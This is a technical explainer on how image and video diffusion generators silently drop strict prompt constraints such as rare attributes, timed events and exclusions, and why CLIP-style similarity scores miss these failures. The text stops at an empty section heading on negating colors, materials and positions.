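# Silent constraint relaxation in image and video generators, and why similarity metrics miss it

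## What silent constraint relaxation is, and how generators and their scores work

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are machine-learning systems that produce a picture or a short clip from a written description, called the prompt. They render common scenes convincingly, but when the prompt contains something unusual or strict, they often return a realistic picture of something more ordinary. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, gave the prompt "a snowy beach with waves" to three video models, Mochi, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX. All three returned a standard tropical or sandy beach without snow, and Mochi's was sunny. The clips contained no notice to the user that the snow was missing.

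In silent constraint relaxation, a generator breaks a constraint stated in the prompt but produces a realistic output and gives the user no notice. The phrase is a description rather than an established term, and no paper appears to use it. The silence matters because people have little reason to check a plausible picture against the prompt. *Exploring the AI Obedience* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can trust a generator in an automated pipeline if its results are unpredictable. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of such failures, gives the example of a medical illustration of a "lesion left of the hippocampus" that looks credible but puts the lesion in the wrong place.

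### Constraints and defaults

A constraint is a part of the prompt that an output either satisfies or violates, such as a count, an exclusion, an unusual attribute or the time of an event. A prompt can contain several constraints. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses prompts such as "There are 5 objects in the scene. At least 2 are red." A picture of three red objects and nothing else satisfies the color constraint but violates the count.

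Kang and Zwicker write this down as a product. In simplified notation, for a prompt that constrains $K$ features of the output:

$$C = s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_K$$

Each $s$ is the score for one feature, such as the environment or the size of an object. It equals 1 if the prompt allows the feature's value and 0 otherwise. Because the scores are multiplied, a single 0 makes the product 0. The snow-free clip scores 1 for the beach, 0 for the snow, and 0 overall.

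Their definition also includes a direction: the generator typically replaces the requested value with one that is common in the training data. That common version of the scene is the default; for the snowy beach, it is a beach in good weather. In a later study, *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) describe a failed clip as a good video of an easier prompt, and support this by generating clips directly from the easier prompt.

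The word "relaxation" comes from optimization, where it usually means deliberately loosening a limit so that a hard problem becomes solvable. *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model lists the constraints of a problem, gives each one an importance weight between 0 and 1, and proposes a range of factors by which each limit may move. A factor of 1 keeps the limit where it was, and a factor above 1 permits a controlled violation. Anyone can inspect those weights and factors afterwards, but an image generator keeps no comparable record of what it gave up. An open-weight generator (one whose weights anyone can download and inspect) returns only pixels, so it has no way to include a warning. A chat assistant built around an image model could add a line of text about the missing snow, so whether a relaxation is silent depends on the whole product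 and not only on the model inside it.

### What falls outside the definition

A refusal is not silent. The system declines the request, and the user knows that the picture does not exist.

A visibly broken output is not silent either. In Kang and Zwicker's tests, the prompt "a rainbow at night in the sky" produced both silent and visible failures. Mochi and HunyuanVideo returned brightly lit scenes with a daytime rainbow, which a viewer could easily accept, while CogVideoX returned a fully dark frame, an obvious failure. Studies that count failures need a rule for such cases. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image generators, labeled severely corrupted images "other", and left them out of its rates. Only 15 images, or 0.5%, received that label, so obvious breakage accounts for very little of what goes wrong in current systems.

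Ambiguity is harder to separate from silent constraint relaxation. A sunny beach is a correct image for the prompt "a beach", which leaves the weather open, but not for "a snowy beach". Kang and Zwicker state that ambiguous prompts are not the source of the failure they study, and *LogicVal* offers some independent support. If unclear wording were the problem, clearer wording should help. On one of the benchmark's tests, longer prompts that spelled out the logic raised the success rate of GPT-Image-2, a closed model from OpenAI (one that users can reach only through a company's service), only from 0.58 to 0.61, and changed the other models' rates by negligible amounts. These prompts were about logical rules, though, so the result may not apply to prompts like "a snowy beach".

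Some constraints also come in degrees. "A lightly crowded subway platform during peak hours", for example, sets no exact limit on the number of passengers. In their guidance-scale study, Kang and Zwicker compared two automatic judging procedures on 201 clips. The procedures agreed perfectly in several categories where the failure was all or nothing, such as the presence of an object that should be absent, but diverged on graded attributes such as "not aggressive". Of the clips on which the procedures disagreed, 49% had received a middling score for following the prompt, compared with 23% of the clips on which they agreed. Any violation rate, meaning the share of outputs that break a stated constraint, depends partly on where the judge sets the threshold for a violation.

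### Names in the literature

Researchers have described parts of this failure under several names, and the names do not cover the same ground.

Kang and Zwicker call the tendency inside the model "default completion bias" and what happens to the output "compositional collapse". Both terms concern rare compositions, which are possible combinations of elements that seldom occur together in training data. Kang and Zwicker leave negation, quantities and relations between objects to future work, so the terms don't cover a road that should be empty but has cars on it. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, use "contextual contradiction", which describes the prompt rather than the output. Two concepts in the prompt conflict because of associations the model has learned. For example, if the model strongly associates butterflies with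 flowers, a butterfly may conflict with a beehive, and part of the request comes out distorted or missing. For video, *TPD* (2026), also by Kang and Zwicker, covers events that should happen late in a clip but never do. It attributes this to the clip staying anchored to an "early-scene prior", the scene as it stands at the start.

Huang and colleagues use the term "over-realization" for cases where something the prompt mentions appears in the image in a way the prompt does not call for. If a prompt ends "no horse anywhere in the scene" and the image shows a horse in a bathroom, the horse is both an over-realization and a broken constraint. The missing snow is not an over-realization, since the snow should have appeared. An over-realization also doesn't have to break a constraint. For the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger," one generator drew a tiger on the team's emblem and banner.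 The comparison did not call for that tiger, but the prompt contains no rule against it.

Huang and colleagues use the word "silent" differently. They call an over-realization silent if the picture is still a coherent scene, and disruptive if the unwanted object contradicts the scene or the prompt. They class every violated exclusion as disruptive, however natural the picture looks. Under the definition above, a realistic street with a car that the user excluded is a silent failure, because the user is not told about it. Their rates for silent and disruptive cases are therefore not directly rates of silent constraint relaxation.

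Li and colleagues, who study instructions with exact values, use the narrowest terms. "Semantic gravity" is the drift of a specified color toward colors that the surrounding words suggest. "Aesthetic inertia" is a pull toward conventional layouts. For example, when they asked for an image divided at 31.5% of its width, they got two nearly equal halves. Both terms rest on case studies with a single model, Qwen-Image, but they usefully extend the idea of silence to violations that people cannot see and a program can easily measure, such as a color that misses its specified code by a few units.

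Vatsa and colleagues use the broader term "compositional fidelity", which in their survey covers negation, counting and spatial relations. They also describe "constraint trading", in which a model satisfies one part of a prompt but breaks another, for instance by getting the layout right but the count wrong.

### From noise to picture

Most of the generators in these studies are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to real pictures in small amounts until only noise is left, and a neural network, the denoiser, learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and, at each of many steps, uses the denoiser to estimate the noise and removes part of it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse to fine, with broad structure appearing first and detail later. A video model does the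 same with all the frames of a clip at once, usually in a compressed form that another network expands into pixels at the end.

A separate neural network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into lists of numbers (vectors), which the denoiser receives as an additional input at every step. The prompt therefore influences each estimate of the noise, but the finished picture may still not match it, because no step compares the picture with the prompt and rejects a mismatch.

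In practice the influence of the text alone tends to be too weak, and most systems amplify it. The standard method is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. Earlier systems had steered the process with a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans removed the need for one by training the denoiser to make predictions both with a condition, such as a text, and without it. At each step the sampler combines the two predictions. In the notation of *How Much To Guide* (2025):

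$$\tilde{\epsilon}(x_t, t, c) = \epsilon(x_t, t) + w\,\left[\, \epsilon(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, t) \,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, and $c$ is the encoded prompt. The denoiser predicts $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ without the text and $\epsilon(x_t, t, c)$ with it. The bracket is the change that the text makes to the prediction, and the guidance scale $w$ multiplies it. At $w = 0$ the text has no effect, at $w = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction with text, and above 1 it exaggerates the text's effect beyond that prediction. For example, if the denoiser predicts 0.20 at one position in the picture without the prompt and 0.25 with it, a scale of 6 gives a guided value of 0.20 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.50.

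The bracket combines the effects of everything in the prompt, and $w$ scales them all equally. A user who wants more snow in "a snowy beach with waves" therefore cannot raise the scale for the snow alone. The scale is also the same for every frame of a clip, as Kang and Zwicker point out, so it cannot place an event late in a video.

Many newer models learn a velocity, a direction in which to move the noisy picture, instead of estimating the noise. Lai and colleagues explain that a guidance term can steer that velocity as well. The distilled version of HunyuanVideo does not compute the prediction without text during normal sampling.

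### Prompt rewriting

Some systems use prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or edits the user's prompt before it reaches the text encoder, usually to add detail. Huang and colleagues could give the exact prompt to the open-weight models they tested, but the closed systems rewrote it internally. Ideogram returns the rewritten prompt to the user, while GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana do not.

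A constraint can therefore disappear before the image model starts. If Nano Banana returns a picture without the requested element, an outside observer cannot tell whether the rewriter deleted the instruction or the image model failed to follow it. Rewriting can also help by turning a difficult request into one the image model handles better. Either way, tests of closed systems measure the rewriter and the image model together.

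### How CLIP compares a picture with a text

To evaluate a generator on thousands of prompts, researchers need automatic scores. Many of these rely on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns images into vectors, called embeddings, and the other turns text into vectors of the same length. The networks were trained on a large collection of captioned images to produce similar embeddings for matching images and captions and dissimilar ones for mismatched pairs. As a result, a photograph of a dog and the sentence "a photo of a dog" have embeddings that are close together.

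Closeness in that space is normally the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a video, researchers such as Kang and Zwicker average it over a sample of frames. A score of this type is a similarity metric. The standard example is CLIPScore, which is essentially this cosine.

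CLIP compresses the entire prompt into one vector and the entire picture into another. The cosine between them measures their overall similarity, without separately checking whether the picture contains snow. A vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also accepts images, can check this directly. Researchers who use one as a "VLM judge" give it the prompt and the output and ask whether the output meets the request. Kang and Zwicker scored their beach clips with both CLIP and a VLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

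## How a rare combination turns into a common one

Kang and Zwicker argue that a failed clip is a good video of an easier prompt. If so, the easier prompt alone should produce the same kind of clip. The main example in their guidance-scale study is a prompt for a tall sandcastle that a wave washes completely flat. Mochi generated a convincing beach and castle, but the castle was still standing in the last frame. When Kang and Zwicker deleted the wave from the prompt and generated another clip, they got the same scene.

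### Writing the default prompt

The easier prompt, called the default prompt, is the original request with its difficult part deleted or replaced by a common version. For a rare composition, Kang and Zwicker replace the unusual element and keep the rest, so "a snowy beach with waves" becomes "a tropical beach with waves". If the prompt asks for an event late in the clip, they delete the event, and if it excludes something, they delete the exclusion. These edits change only the text, so the same default prompt can be used with every video model.

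Their DCR paper gives the procedure for rare compositions in more detail, under the name "attractor prompt". Kang and Zwicker gave GPT-4o a fixed instruction to rewrite each prompt as the most common version of the same scene, changing only the rare element. They then reviewed the rewrites by hand to confirm that the rare element was gone, that the surroundings remained and that nothing new had come in. Some of the resulting pairs are:

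| Request | Default prompt |
|---|---|
| a snowy beach with waves | a tropical beach with waves |
| a lighthouse located in a grassy meadow | a lighthouse on a rocky coast |
| a glowing clay pot | a clay pot under natural lighting |
| a tiny bench on a coin | a bench on the ground |
| a wet fire burning with visible flames | a fire burning with visible flames |

The edits differ in size, from removing only the word "wet" in the fire example to moving the lighthouse to another landscape. GPT-4o wrote the defaults without input from the video generator or its training data, so they reflect a language model's idea of what is common. The generator may fall back on a different scene.

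### How well the default prompt matches failed clips

As a check, Kang and Zwicker generated 24 clips from default prompts alone, eight each for rare compositions, timed events and exclusions. A VLM judge found the default scene in 6 of the 8 rare-composition clips and all 8 timed-event clips. It also found the default scene in 4 of the 8 exclusion clips, but Kang and Zwicker consider that count uninformative because a prompt for a highway at sunset can produce an empty road by accident.

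Eight clips per type is a very small sample. An exact 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 8 trials runs from about 35% to 97%. The check shows only that easy prompts usually produce easy scenes. The account also requires failed clips to look like those scenes, and the evidence for that is mostly side-by-side examples.

The DCR paper contains three such comparisons, all on Mochi. For the snowy beach, the failed clip and the default clip both showed a sunny beach without snow. For the rainbow at night, Kang and Zwicker report a daytime or twilight rainbow in the failed clip and a similar warm twilight in the default clip. The glowing clay pot fits less well, because the failed clip showed a glowing sphere while the default prompt produced a dimly lit clay pot. Mochi kept the glow and lost the pot, although the default clip would lead us to expect the reverse.

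The judge for rare compositions sees the default prompt and marks a violation when the clip shows the default scene instead of the requested one. Violations therefore resemble the default partly by definition, so the failure labels cannot show whether rare combinations turn into common ones.

Kang and Zwicker's own viewing of clips is more independent evidence. They watched 72 clips that still failed after the DCR correction, which steers denoising away from the default. In 42 of them, they saw a scene other than the one in the default prompt. They compared 29 of those 42 with Mochi's uncorrected output for the same prompts, and none matched. The correction may have caused these new scenes, so the clips are weak evidence about what Mochi does without it. They do show that the default is not the only scene that can replace the requested one.

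### Demand

The default prompt also makes it possible to measure how much the difficult part of a request matters to the denoiser. Kang and Zwicker call this measure demand. In the notation of the guidance formula, with $p$ for the request and $p^\circ$ for its default prompt:

$$D(p) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert \epsilon(x_t, t, p) - \epsilon(x_t, t, p^\circ) \rVert}{\lVert \epsilon(x_t, t, p) - \epsilon(x_t, t) \rVert}$$

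The calculation uses an ordinary sampling run on the full request. At step $t$, the denoiser makes three predictions for the partly denoised clip $x_t$: one with the request, one with the default prompt and one with no text. All three start from the same $x_t$, so only the text can make them differ.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the snowy beach, the numerator is the size of the change in the prediction when "tropical" becomes "snowy". The denominator is the size of the difference between the prediction with the whole request and the prediction with no text. Classifier-free guidance multiplies this same difference. Dividing by the denominator removes differences in scale between models. The sum then averages the ratio over the chosen set of steps, $T$.

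The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the whole request changes the prediction by lengths of 10, 8 and 5 at three steps, and the switch from "tropical" to "snowy" changes it by 2, 2 and 1.5. The ratios are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and demand is their average, 0.25. If a second request changed the prediction by the same total lengths, but its switch changed it by 7, 6 and 4, the ratios would be 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and demand would be 0.75.

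If demand is near 0, the denoiser makes almost the same prediction for the request as for the default prompt, so the snow barely affects the clip. If it is near 1, the difficult part changes the prediction about as much as the entire text does. Demand cannot be negative, but it can exceed 1. It does not measure direction, so a high value may reflect a change toward the requested scene or away from it.

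The same request can have a different demand on each model. In one example Kang and Zwicker chose, a request for a lightly crowded stadium had a demand of 0.21 on Mochi, which failed, and 0.55 on CogVideoX, which produced the sparse crowd.

The measure can be computed without a judge or a finished video. Kang and Zwicker averaged it over only the first quarter of the steps and got almost the same ranking of prompts as from the full run, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.88. They use this early version throughout. It also changed little with different random seeds, which set the starting noise.

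### What demand predicts

Kang and Zwicker computed demand for 400 rare-composition prompts on each of three models and compared it with the judge's verdict on one clip per prompt. On all three, the prompts that failed had lower demand on average than the prompts that succeeded:

| Model | Correlation of demand with failure | AUROC, text features only | AUROC, demand added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mochi | −0.176 | 0.588 | 0.628 |
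| HunyuanVideo | −0.345 | 0.748 | 0.782 |
| CogVideoX | −0.070 | 0.689 | 0.739 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen succeeding one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The text features are the prompt's category, its length and complexity, a rating of how rare the scene is, and the distance in the text encoder between the request and its default prompt.

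Kang and Zwicker interpret the negative correlations as a sign that the model responds weakly to the difficult part of the prompt. In a typical failure, that part barely changes the prediction, so denoising stays close to the path it would take for the default prompt, and the clip shows a sunny beach. Their guidance-scale experiments fit this interpretation, since on Mochi a larger scale repaired more of the high-demand rare-composition failures, where there was more response to amplify.

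The loss does not seem to happen in the text encoder. Among rare compositions, the encoder's distance between the request and the default prompt predicted failure no better than guessing. Demand, which compares the same two texts by running them through the denoiser, adds some information about failure on every model.

These correlations are weak, however. A correlation of −0.345 accounts for about 12% of the variation in outcomes, and −0.176 for about 3%. With 400 prompts, chance alone could easily produce the −0.070 on CogVideoX. For prompts that exclude something, the correlation is positive, so a weak response cannot explain every kind of broken constraint. Kang and Zwicker recommend using demand to guide what to try after a failure, but advise against using it to predict whether a single prompt will fail.

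Variation between random seeds also limits any such prediction. About a third of the rare-composition prompts that failed in one uncorrected run on Mochi succeeded in another run with a different seed. A score assigned to a prompt is the same for both runs, so it cannot predict which one will succeed.

### Associations that compete with the request

Demand measures the size of a response but does not explain why the response is small. One possible reason is the contextual contradictions that Huberman and colleagues study, in which the model ties one part of the prompt to something incompatible with another part. For example, a model that ties Disneyland to happiness will have trouble with a person crying there, even though Disneyland and crying are not opposites.

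They looked for these ties in attention maps, which show how strongly each word of a prompt influences each region of a picture. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influenced the wolf's mouth and also a moon that the prompt didn't mention. Similarly, the word "dragon" influenced flames.

For "a woman writing with a dart", the model drew a pen, the usual tool for writing. Both "writing" and "dart" influenced the region around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger effect. The dart therefore reached the denoiser but was overridden. This could be one way a difficult element ends up having little effect on the prediction. The link to demand is a conjecture, though, because Huberman and colleagues did not measure demand, and they show attention maps for a few prompts without counting how often such competition leads to failure.

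### When the outcome takes shape

Kang and Zwicker recorded demand at every denoising step for 47 prompts, covering three types of failure, to find out when failing and succeeding prompts begin to differ. On Mochi, the gap between failing and succeeding rare compositions reached its full size within the first quarter of the steps. It was about that large again near the halfway point, then closed about three quarters of the way through and did not reopen. The gap on CogVideoX was also largest in the first quarter, while on HunyuanVideo it opened only at the end of that quarter. Kang and Zwicker conclude that the early steps, which form the layout, determine whether a prompt will fail.

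The DCR paper seems to point to a later moment. At each step, Kang and Zwicker compared how the request and the default prompt each change the prediction made without text. The cosine between the directions of these two changes fell to about 0.5 in the middle of generation and rose above 0.9 only in the last steps. They describe the middle as the phase that decides the composition.

The two measurements are compatible, because they answer different questions. Simple geometry connects them. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two directions and $\rho$ is the length of the default prompt's change divided by the length of the request's change, then demand at a single step is

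$$D_t = \sqrt{1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho\cos\varphi}$$

With equal lengths ($\rho = 1$), a cosine of 0.5 gives a demand of 1, and a cosine of 0.9 gives about 0.45. A wide angle in mid-generation therefore means that the denoiser separates the two prompts most strongly at that time, whether or not the clip succeeds. The gap in demand is the difference between failing and succeeding prompts. In another invented example, demand could be 0.4 for failing prompts and 0.6 for succeeding ones early on, then 0.9 and 1.1 in the middle. Demand would peak in the middle, but the gap would be 0.2 at both times.

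The angles also do little to explain why DCR succeeds on some prompts and fails on others. Over the middle 60% of the steps, the average cosine was 0.617 for prompts that had succeeded with DCR and 0.642 for those that had failed. The correction was also active during these runs, so the measurements do not describe ordinary sampling.

It is still disputed whether the early steps settle the result, but DCR's design suggests that they don't. Its correction starts after 20% of the steps, and its strength grows with the square of its progress through the active period. At the 25% mark the correction has less than 1% of its full strength, yet it lowers the violation rate. The first quarter makes failure more predictable under ordinary sampling, but later steps can still change the result.

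Huberman and colleagues take a stricter view, at least of layout. They tracked the image that the model FLUX was heading toward at successive steps for the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". The early steps produced a night scene with a moon, and the later steps did not undo it. When they started with a dog and a bird instead and switched to the full prompt later, the scene stayed in daylight and the animals became a wolf and a bat. Their substitutions take effect within roughly the first 12 of 50 steps, which is close to Kang and Zwicker's first quarter. Switching too late changed only fine details.

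How late in sampling a feature can still be changed probably depends on the feature. *Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) alternated between a rare prompt and a related common one during sampling, and varied the step at which it dropped the common prompt. For unusual textures and properties such as hair, dropping it at step 5 or 10 of 50 gave worse results than dropping it later. For unusual shapes, dropping it early gave better results. A snowy beach and a sandy one can share a layout, so it may be possible to correct sand to snow later in sampling than noon to night.

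### Rarity in the training data

The usual explanation is that the model saw few examples of the requested combination in training. Kang and Zwicker call this plausible but say they did not measure it. Instead, they had a language model rate how rare each scene is in the real world. Within rare compositions, a predictor that used this rating and the other text features, but not the category, performed at about chance on Mochi (AUROC 0.523) and CogVideoX (0.520), but reached 0.705 on HunyuanVideo.

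This is weak evidence against the usual explanation. The ratings hardly varied (63% of the prompts received a 6 or a 7 on a seven-point scale), so they cannot separate failures from successes. Rarity in the world also differs from rarity in training data, since pictures of unicorns are easy to find even though unicorns do not exist.

Park and colleagues measured this more directly. They asked Stable Diffusion 3, an open-weight image model, for "a flower-patterned" version of many animals, and counted how often each animal's name appears in LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images. Accuracy was lower for rarer names. It recovered considerably when they prompted the model with "flower-patterned bear", which it draws easily as a toy bear, for a few early steps of generation before returning to the requested animal.

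The experiment supports a role for frequency, but its counts are for single words, so they do not show how often a flower pattern and a given animal occur together. LAION-400M is also a stand-in for the data used to train Stable Diffusion 3. The recovery shows that the model had learned what the rarer animals look like, because otherwise a few steps spent on a bear would not have helped. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) reports a similar benefit in several diffusion models from moving gradually between a frequent prompt and the rare one.

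Scores on two benchmarks also suggest that image generators do worse on rare concepts. GPT-4 judged that 98.1% of the prompts in RareBench, Park and colleagues' test set, contain a rare concept, compared with 17.4% in the older T2I-CompBench. On prompts about texture, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 53.1 out of 100 on RareBench and 91.3 on T2I-CompBench. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

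Park and colleagues also give a small mathematical model of scarce data, in which a picture has two coordinates, one for an attribute such as "furry" and one for the animal. For the frequent "furry dog", the generator has learned the correct distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. For the rare "furry frog", it has learned the correct center, but its standard deviation in the attribute, $\sigma$, is far too large. The 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions, which measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other, is $\sigma - 1$.

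In the illustration, $\sigma$ is 20, so the distance is 19. At each point, the generator follows the direction in which probability rises fastest. Mixing 80% of the frog's direction with 20% of the dog's reduces the distance to about 2.3, even though the two centers are 10 apart.

This shows how a common prompt can steady a rare one. But in the model, scarcity only scatters results around the right answer. Kang and Zwicker's beaches consistently err toward sun and sand, which a larger spread alone does not produce. An account based on frequency also needs something that pulls results toward the common scene, such as the learned associations that Huberman and colleagues describe. They assume that these associations come from the training data, and they do not count examples either.

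A model may be able to draw a rare combination even if it usually fails to. In *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues attribute failures on uncommon concepts partly to the uneven frequency of concepts in web data, but they also found that carefully chosen seeds produce those concepts correctly. A direct test of whether rarity causes these failures would count how often both elements of each request appear together in a model's training captions, then compare those counts with the model's failures while holding the frequency of each single word constant.

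## How naming something to exclude it can put it in the picture

Rarity does little to explain why generators break exclusions, since empty highways at sunset are not rare and most photographs of bathrooms contain no horse. A generator might ignore the words "with no vehicles" and draw a highway with cars, which is the more common scene. Or the word "vehicles" might itself cause the generator to draw them.

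Huang and colleagues ran a test that separates these two explanations. They took prompts that exclude an object, replaced the object's name with a blank and generated the images again. In 192 of their 200 exclusion prompts, the object would not normally be in the scene, like a horse in a bathroom. With the name blanked out, the object appeared in at most 3% of any generator's images. With the name in place, the five open-weight models drew it in 34% to 64% of their images, and the three closed systems in at most 12%. For objects that would not otherwise be in the scene, the mention itself must cause them to appear. The result may not apply to prompts for a highway without cars, since cars can appear there even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

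### A strong response to the excluded words

Kang and Zwicker found a related pattern in video models. For an exclusion, demand measures how much the denoiser's prediction changes when, for example, "with no vehicles" is added to "a highway at sunset". Exclusions with higher demand tended to fail more, with correlations between demand and failure of +0.092 on Mochi, +0.148 on CogVideoX and +0.290 on HunyuanVideo. In contrast, rare compositions that failed had lower demand than those that succeeded.

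They interpret this to mean that the words "no vehicles" change the prediction a great deal, but toward vehicles. Ordinary guidance would not prevent this, because it amplifies the whole prompt equally, including whatever the word "vehicles" contributes. *NEGATE* (Kang and Lin, 2026) cites psycholinguistic studies suggesting that people process a negation by first activating the idea being negated and then inhibiting it. By analogy, the generator may activate the idea without inhibiting it.

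The correlations alone are weak support for this interpretation because demand does not measure direction. The largest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in outcomes, and with 400 prompts per model, chance could plausibly produce the correlation on Mochi. When Kang and Zwicker measured demand again on 64 of the exclusion prompts with three different seeds, it was nearly the same for failures and successes each time.

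The mix of prompts is another difficulty. The set contains eight kinds of negation, from absent objects to double negatives such as "not unlit", and their failure rates differ widely. One kind implies an exclusion through the word "only", with no negation word, and no model failed on any of these prompts. This fits the idea that naming the forbidden thing causes the failures, since these prompts name what is allowed instead. But if they also have low demand, they could produce part of the positive correlation by themselves. Kang and Zwicker controlled for category when they tested demand on rare compositions, but not when they computed the correlations for exclusions.

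If guidance is pushing toward the forbidden content, a larger guidance scale should also cause more failures. On Mochi, three larger scales left the number of failures almost unchanged. On CogVideoX, raising the scale from 7 to 12 reduced the failure rate on exclusions from 38.8% to 25.5%. Kang and Zwicker accept that the Mochi results show only that no scale they tried corrects the response.

NEGATE provides better evidence about direction. This correction removes part of the guidance update when the update points too far toward the excluded content. It repaired half of the exclusion failures on Mochi, which suggests that the updates were pushing toward that content.

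### Four ways to mention something without requesting it

Exclusions are one case of a wider problem. Huang and colleagues start from mental-spaces theory, an account of meaning by the linguist Gilles Fauconnier. In this theory, some expressions set up a separate "space" alongside the scene a sentence describes, and the things inside that space are not part of the scene. An image generator should draw only the scene. Over-realization occurs when it draws something from another space as part of the scene. Huang and colleagues distinguish four situations:

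- **Negation.** A prompt describes a cat on a couch and a dog on the floor, "with no book in sight". The book should not appear in any form.
- **Mental states.** Maya stands on a ridge and believes that a fierce tiger is there. The tiger may appear in a thought bubble, but the picture should not show it as a real animal on the ridge.
- **Figures of speech.** "His vest is as green as a cucumber" describes a color. A stylized poster might include the cucumber, but a realistic photograph should not.
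- **Hidden objects.** A man holds a whiteboard against his chest, and "Good luck!" is on the hidden side. The words may appear in a reflection, for example, but not on the side facing the viewer.

Only the first situation contains an explicit exclusion. Prompts with hidden objects still set a constraint, because a picture of an open jar violates a request for a closed one. An extra cucumber and the tiger on the coach's team emblem don't violate anything in the prompt.

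Over-realization is silent when the picture still makes sense and disruptive when it doesn't. For the cucumber prompt, SD3.5-Large, an open-weight model from the Stable Diffusion family, produced a disruptive result by putting a cucumber on the man's head. In another prompt, a thirsty girl in a math class wonders whether she can buy apple juice after the lesson. The same model added apple juice to the picture, and the annotators labeled the result silent because a drink can plausibly be in a classroom. Across the eight generators, 79% of the over-realizations of hidden objects were disruptive, compared with 69% for mental states and 35% for figures of speech. This makes sense because a stray object from a comparison can fit into many scenes, while a visible "hidden" object contradicts the prompt.

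When an open-weight model produced a silent image, its image from another seed was also an over-realization 90% of the time, and 33% of these second images were disruptive. Huang and colleagues therefore treat silent cases as warnings. Figures of speech are an exception, because only 5% of their silent cases became disruptive with the other seed.

Annotators can disagree, however, about whether an image is an over-realization. One prompt compares a new employee to a sponge soaking up water, and the generator drew a sponge in the office. One annotator thought an office could plausibly contain a sponge, and the other thought it did not belong there. The two annotators chose no labels in common for 588 of the 2,841 labeled images. In 245 of those, they agreed on whether the image was an over-realization and disagreed only about its form. In another 266, they disagreed about whether it was an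 over-realization at all.

If mentioning an object is enough to make a model draw it, adding a sentence that forbids the object could backfire. Huang and colleagues tested this by appending a sentence such as "No tiger should appear in the image" to the prompts about mental states and to half of the prompts with figures of speech. For mental states, the open-weight models drew the object in 86% of images without the extra sentence and 85% with it. For figures of speech, the share rose from 54% to 66%, and it rose for each of the five models. The original prompts had fewer images per model, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the extra sentence clearly did not help.

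GPT-Image-1.5, a closed system, followed the same sentence well. The target's share fell from 89% to 14% for mental states and from 57% to 8% for figures of speech. The improvement could come from the system's internal prompt rewriter, which may remove the word.

### How much attention the target and the cue words get

Huang and colleagues recorded attention in the denoisers of the open-weight models, FLUX.1-dev, SD3.5-Large and Qwen-Image. This is the same signal that Huberman and colleagues mapped. The share of attention that a word receives is a rough measure of how much the model uses that word to make the picture.

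They needed a comparison in which the prompt really does request the target. For each prompt they wrote a control by hand that keeps the target word but replaces the cue words, the words that should hold the target back, such as "no", "imagines", "like" or "hidden". "His vest is as green as a cucumber" became "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber." They generated both versions from the same seed and compared the attention shares:

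| Model | Attention to the target, relative to a requested target | Same, negation prompts only | Attention to cue words, relative to ordinary words | Same, negation prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| SD3.5-Large | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The ratios in the second column are 0.83 to 0.90, close to the value of 1 that would mean the denoiser attends to a merely mentioned object as much as to a requested one. The word "no" and its equivalents reduce attention to the target by only 15% to 21%. For hidden objects, the cue words make almost no difference, with ratios of 0.97 to 0.99. The cue words themselves get less attention than ordinary words on all three models, and less than half as much in negation prompts on SD3.5-Large.

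The failure rate also varies with the shares of attention that the target and the cue words receive. On FLUX.1-dev, over-realization rose from 44% of the images where the target had the smallest share of attention to 77% where it had the largest. It fell from 60% to 25% as the cue words' share increased. The other two models showed the same trends.

These are correlations, because Huang and colleagues measured attention without changing it. The failure may cause the high attention, since once a denoiser starts to form a cucumber, the regions that contain it will naturally attend to the word "cucumber". In the cucumber example, attention was indeed concentrated on the man's head, where the cucumber appeared. Prompts with high and low shares also differ in wording and content, which could explain the correlations. Prompt length alone probably doesn't explain them, because a short prompt should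 raise the shares of both target and cue words, but one share rose with failure and the other fell.

A word's attention share also doesn't measure what the word contributes. The text encoder adjusts each word's vector to the rest of the sentence before the denoiser receives it. The vector for "book" may therefore differ between "no book" and "a book", so the word can contribute different information even when its attention share is the same.

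One result from Qwen-Image fits poorly with the simple account that attention to the excluded object causes it to appear. Qwen's own prompt rewriter turns a short exclusion into a separate clause, such as "No toilet is visible in the frame". After the rewrite, attention to the target fell from 0.82 to 0.58 times that of an average word in the prompt, yet the rate of broken exclusions rose from 64% to 81%. The comparison is imperfect because the rewritten prompts are about five times longer, but less attention to the target did not keep it out of the picture. A stronger test would lower attention to the target during generation, leave the prompt unchanged and count how often the target still appears.

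### Negating a color, a material or a position

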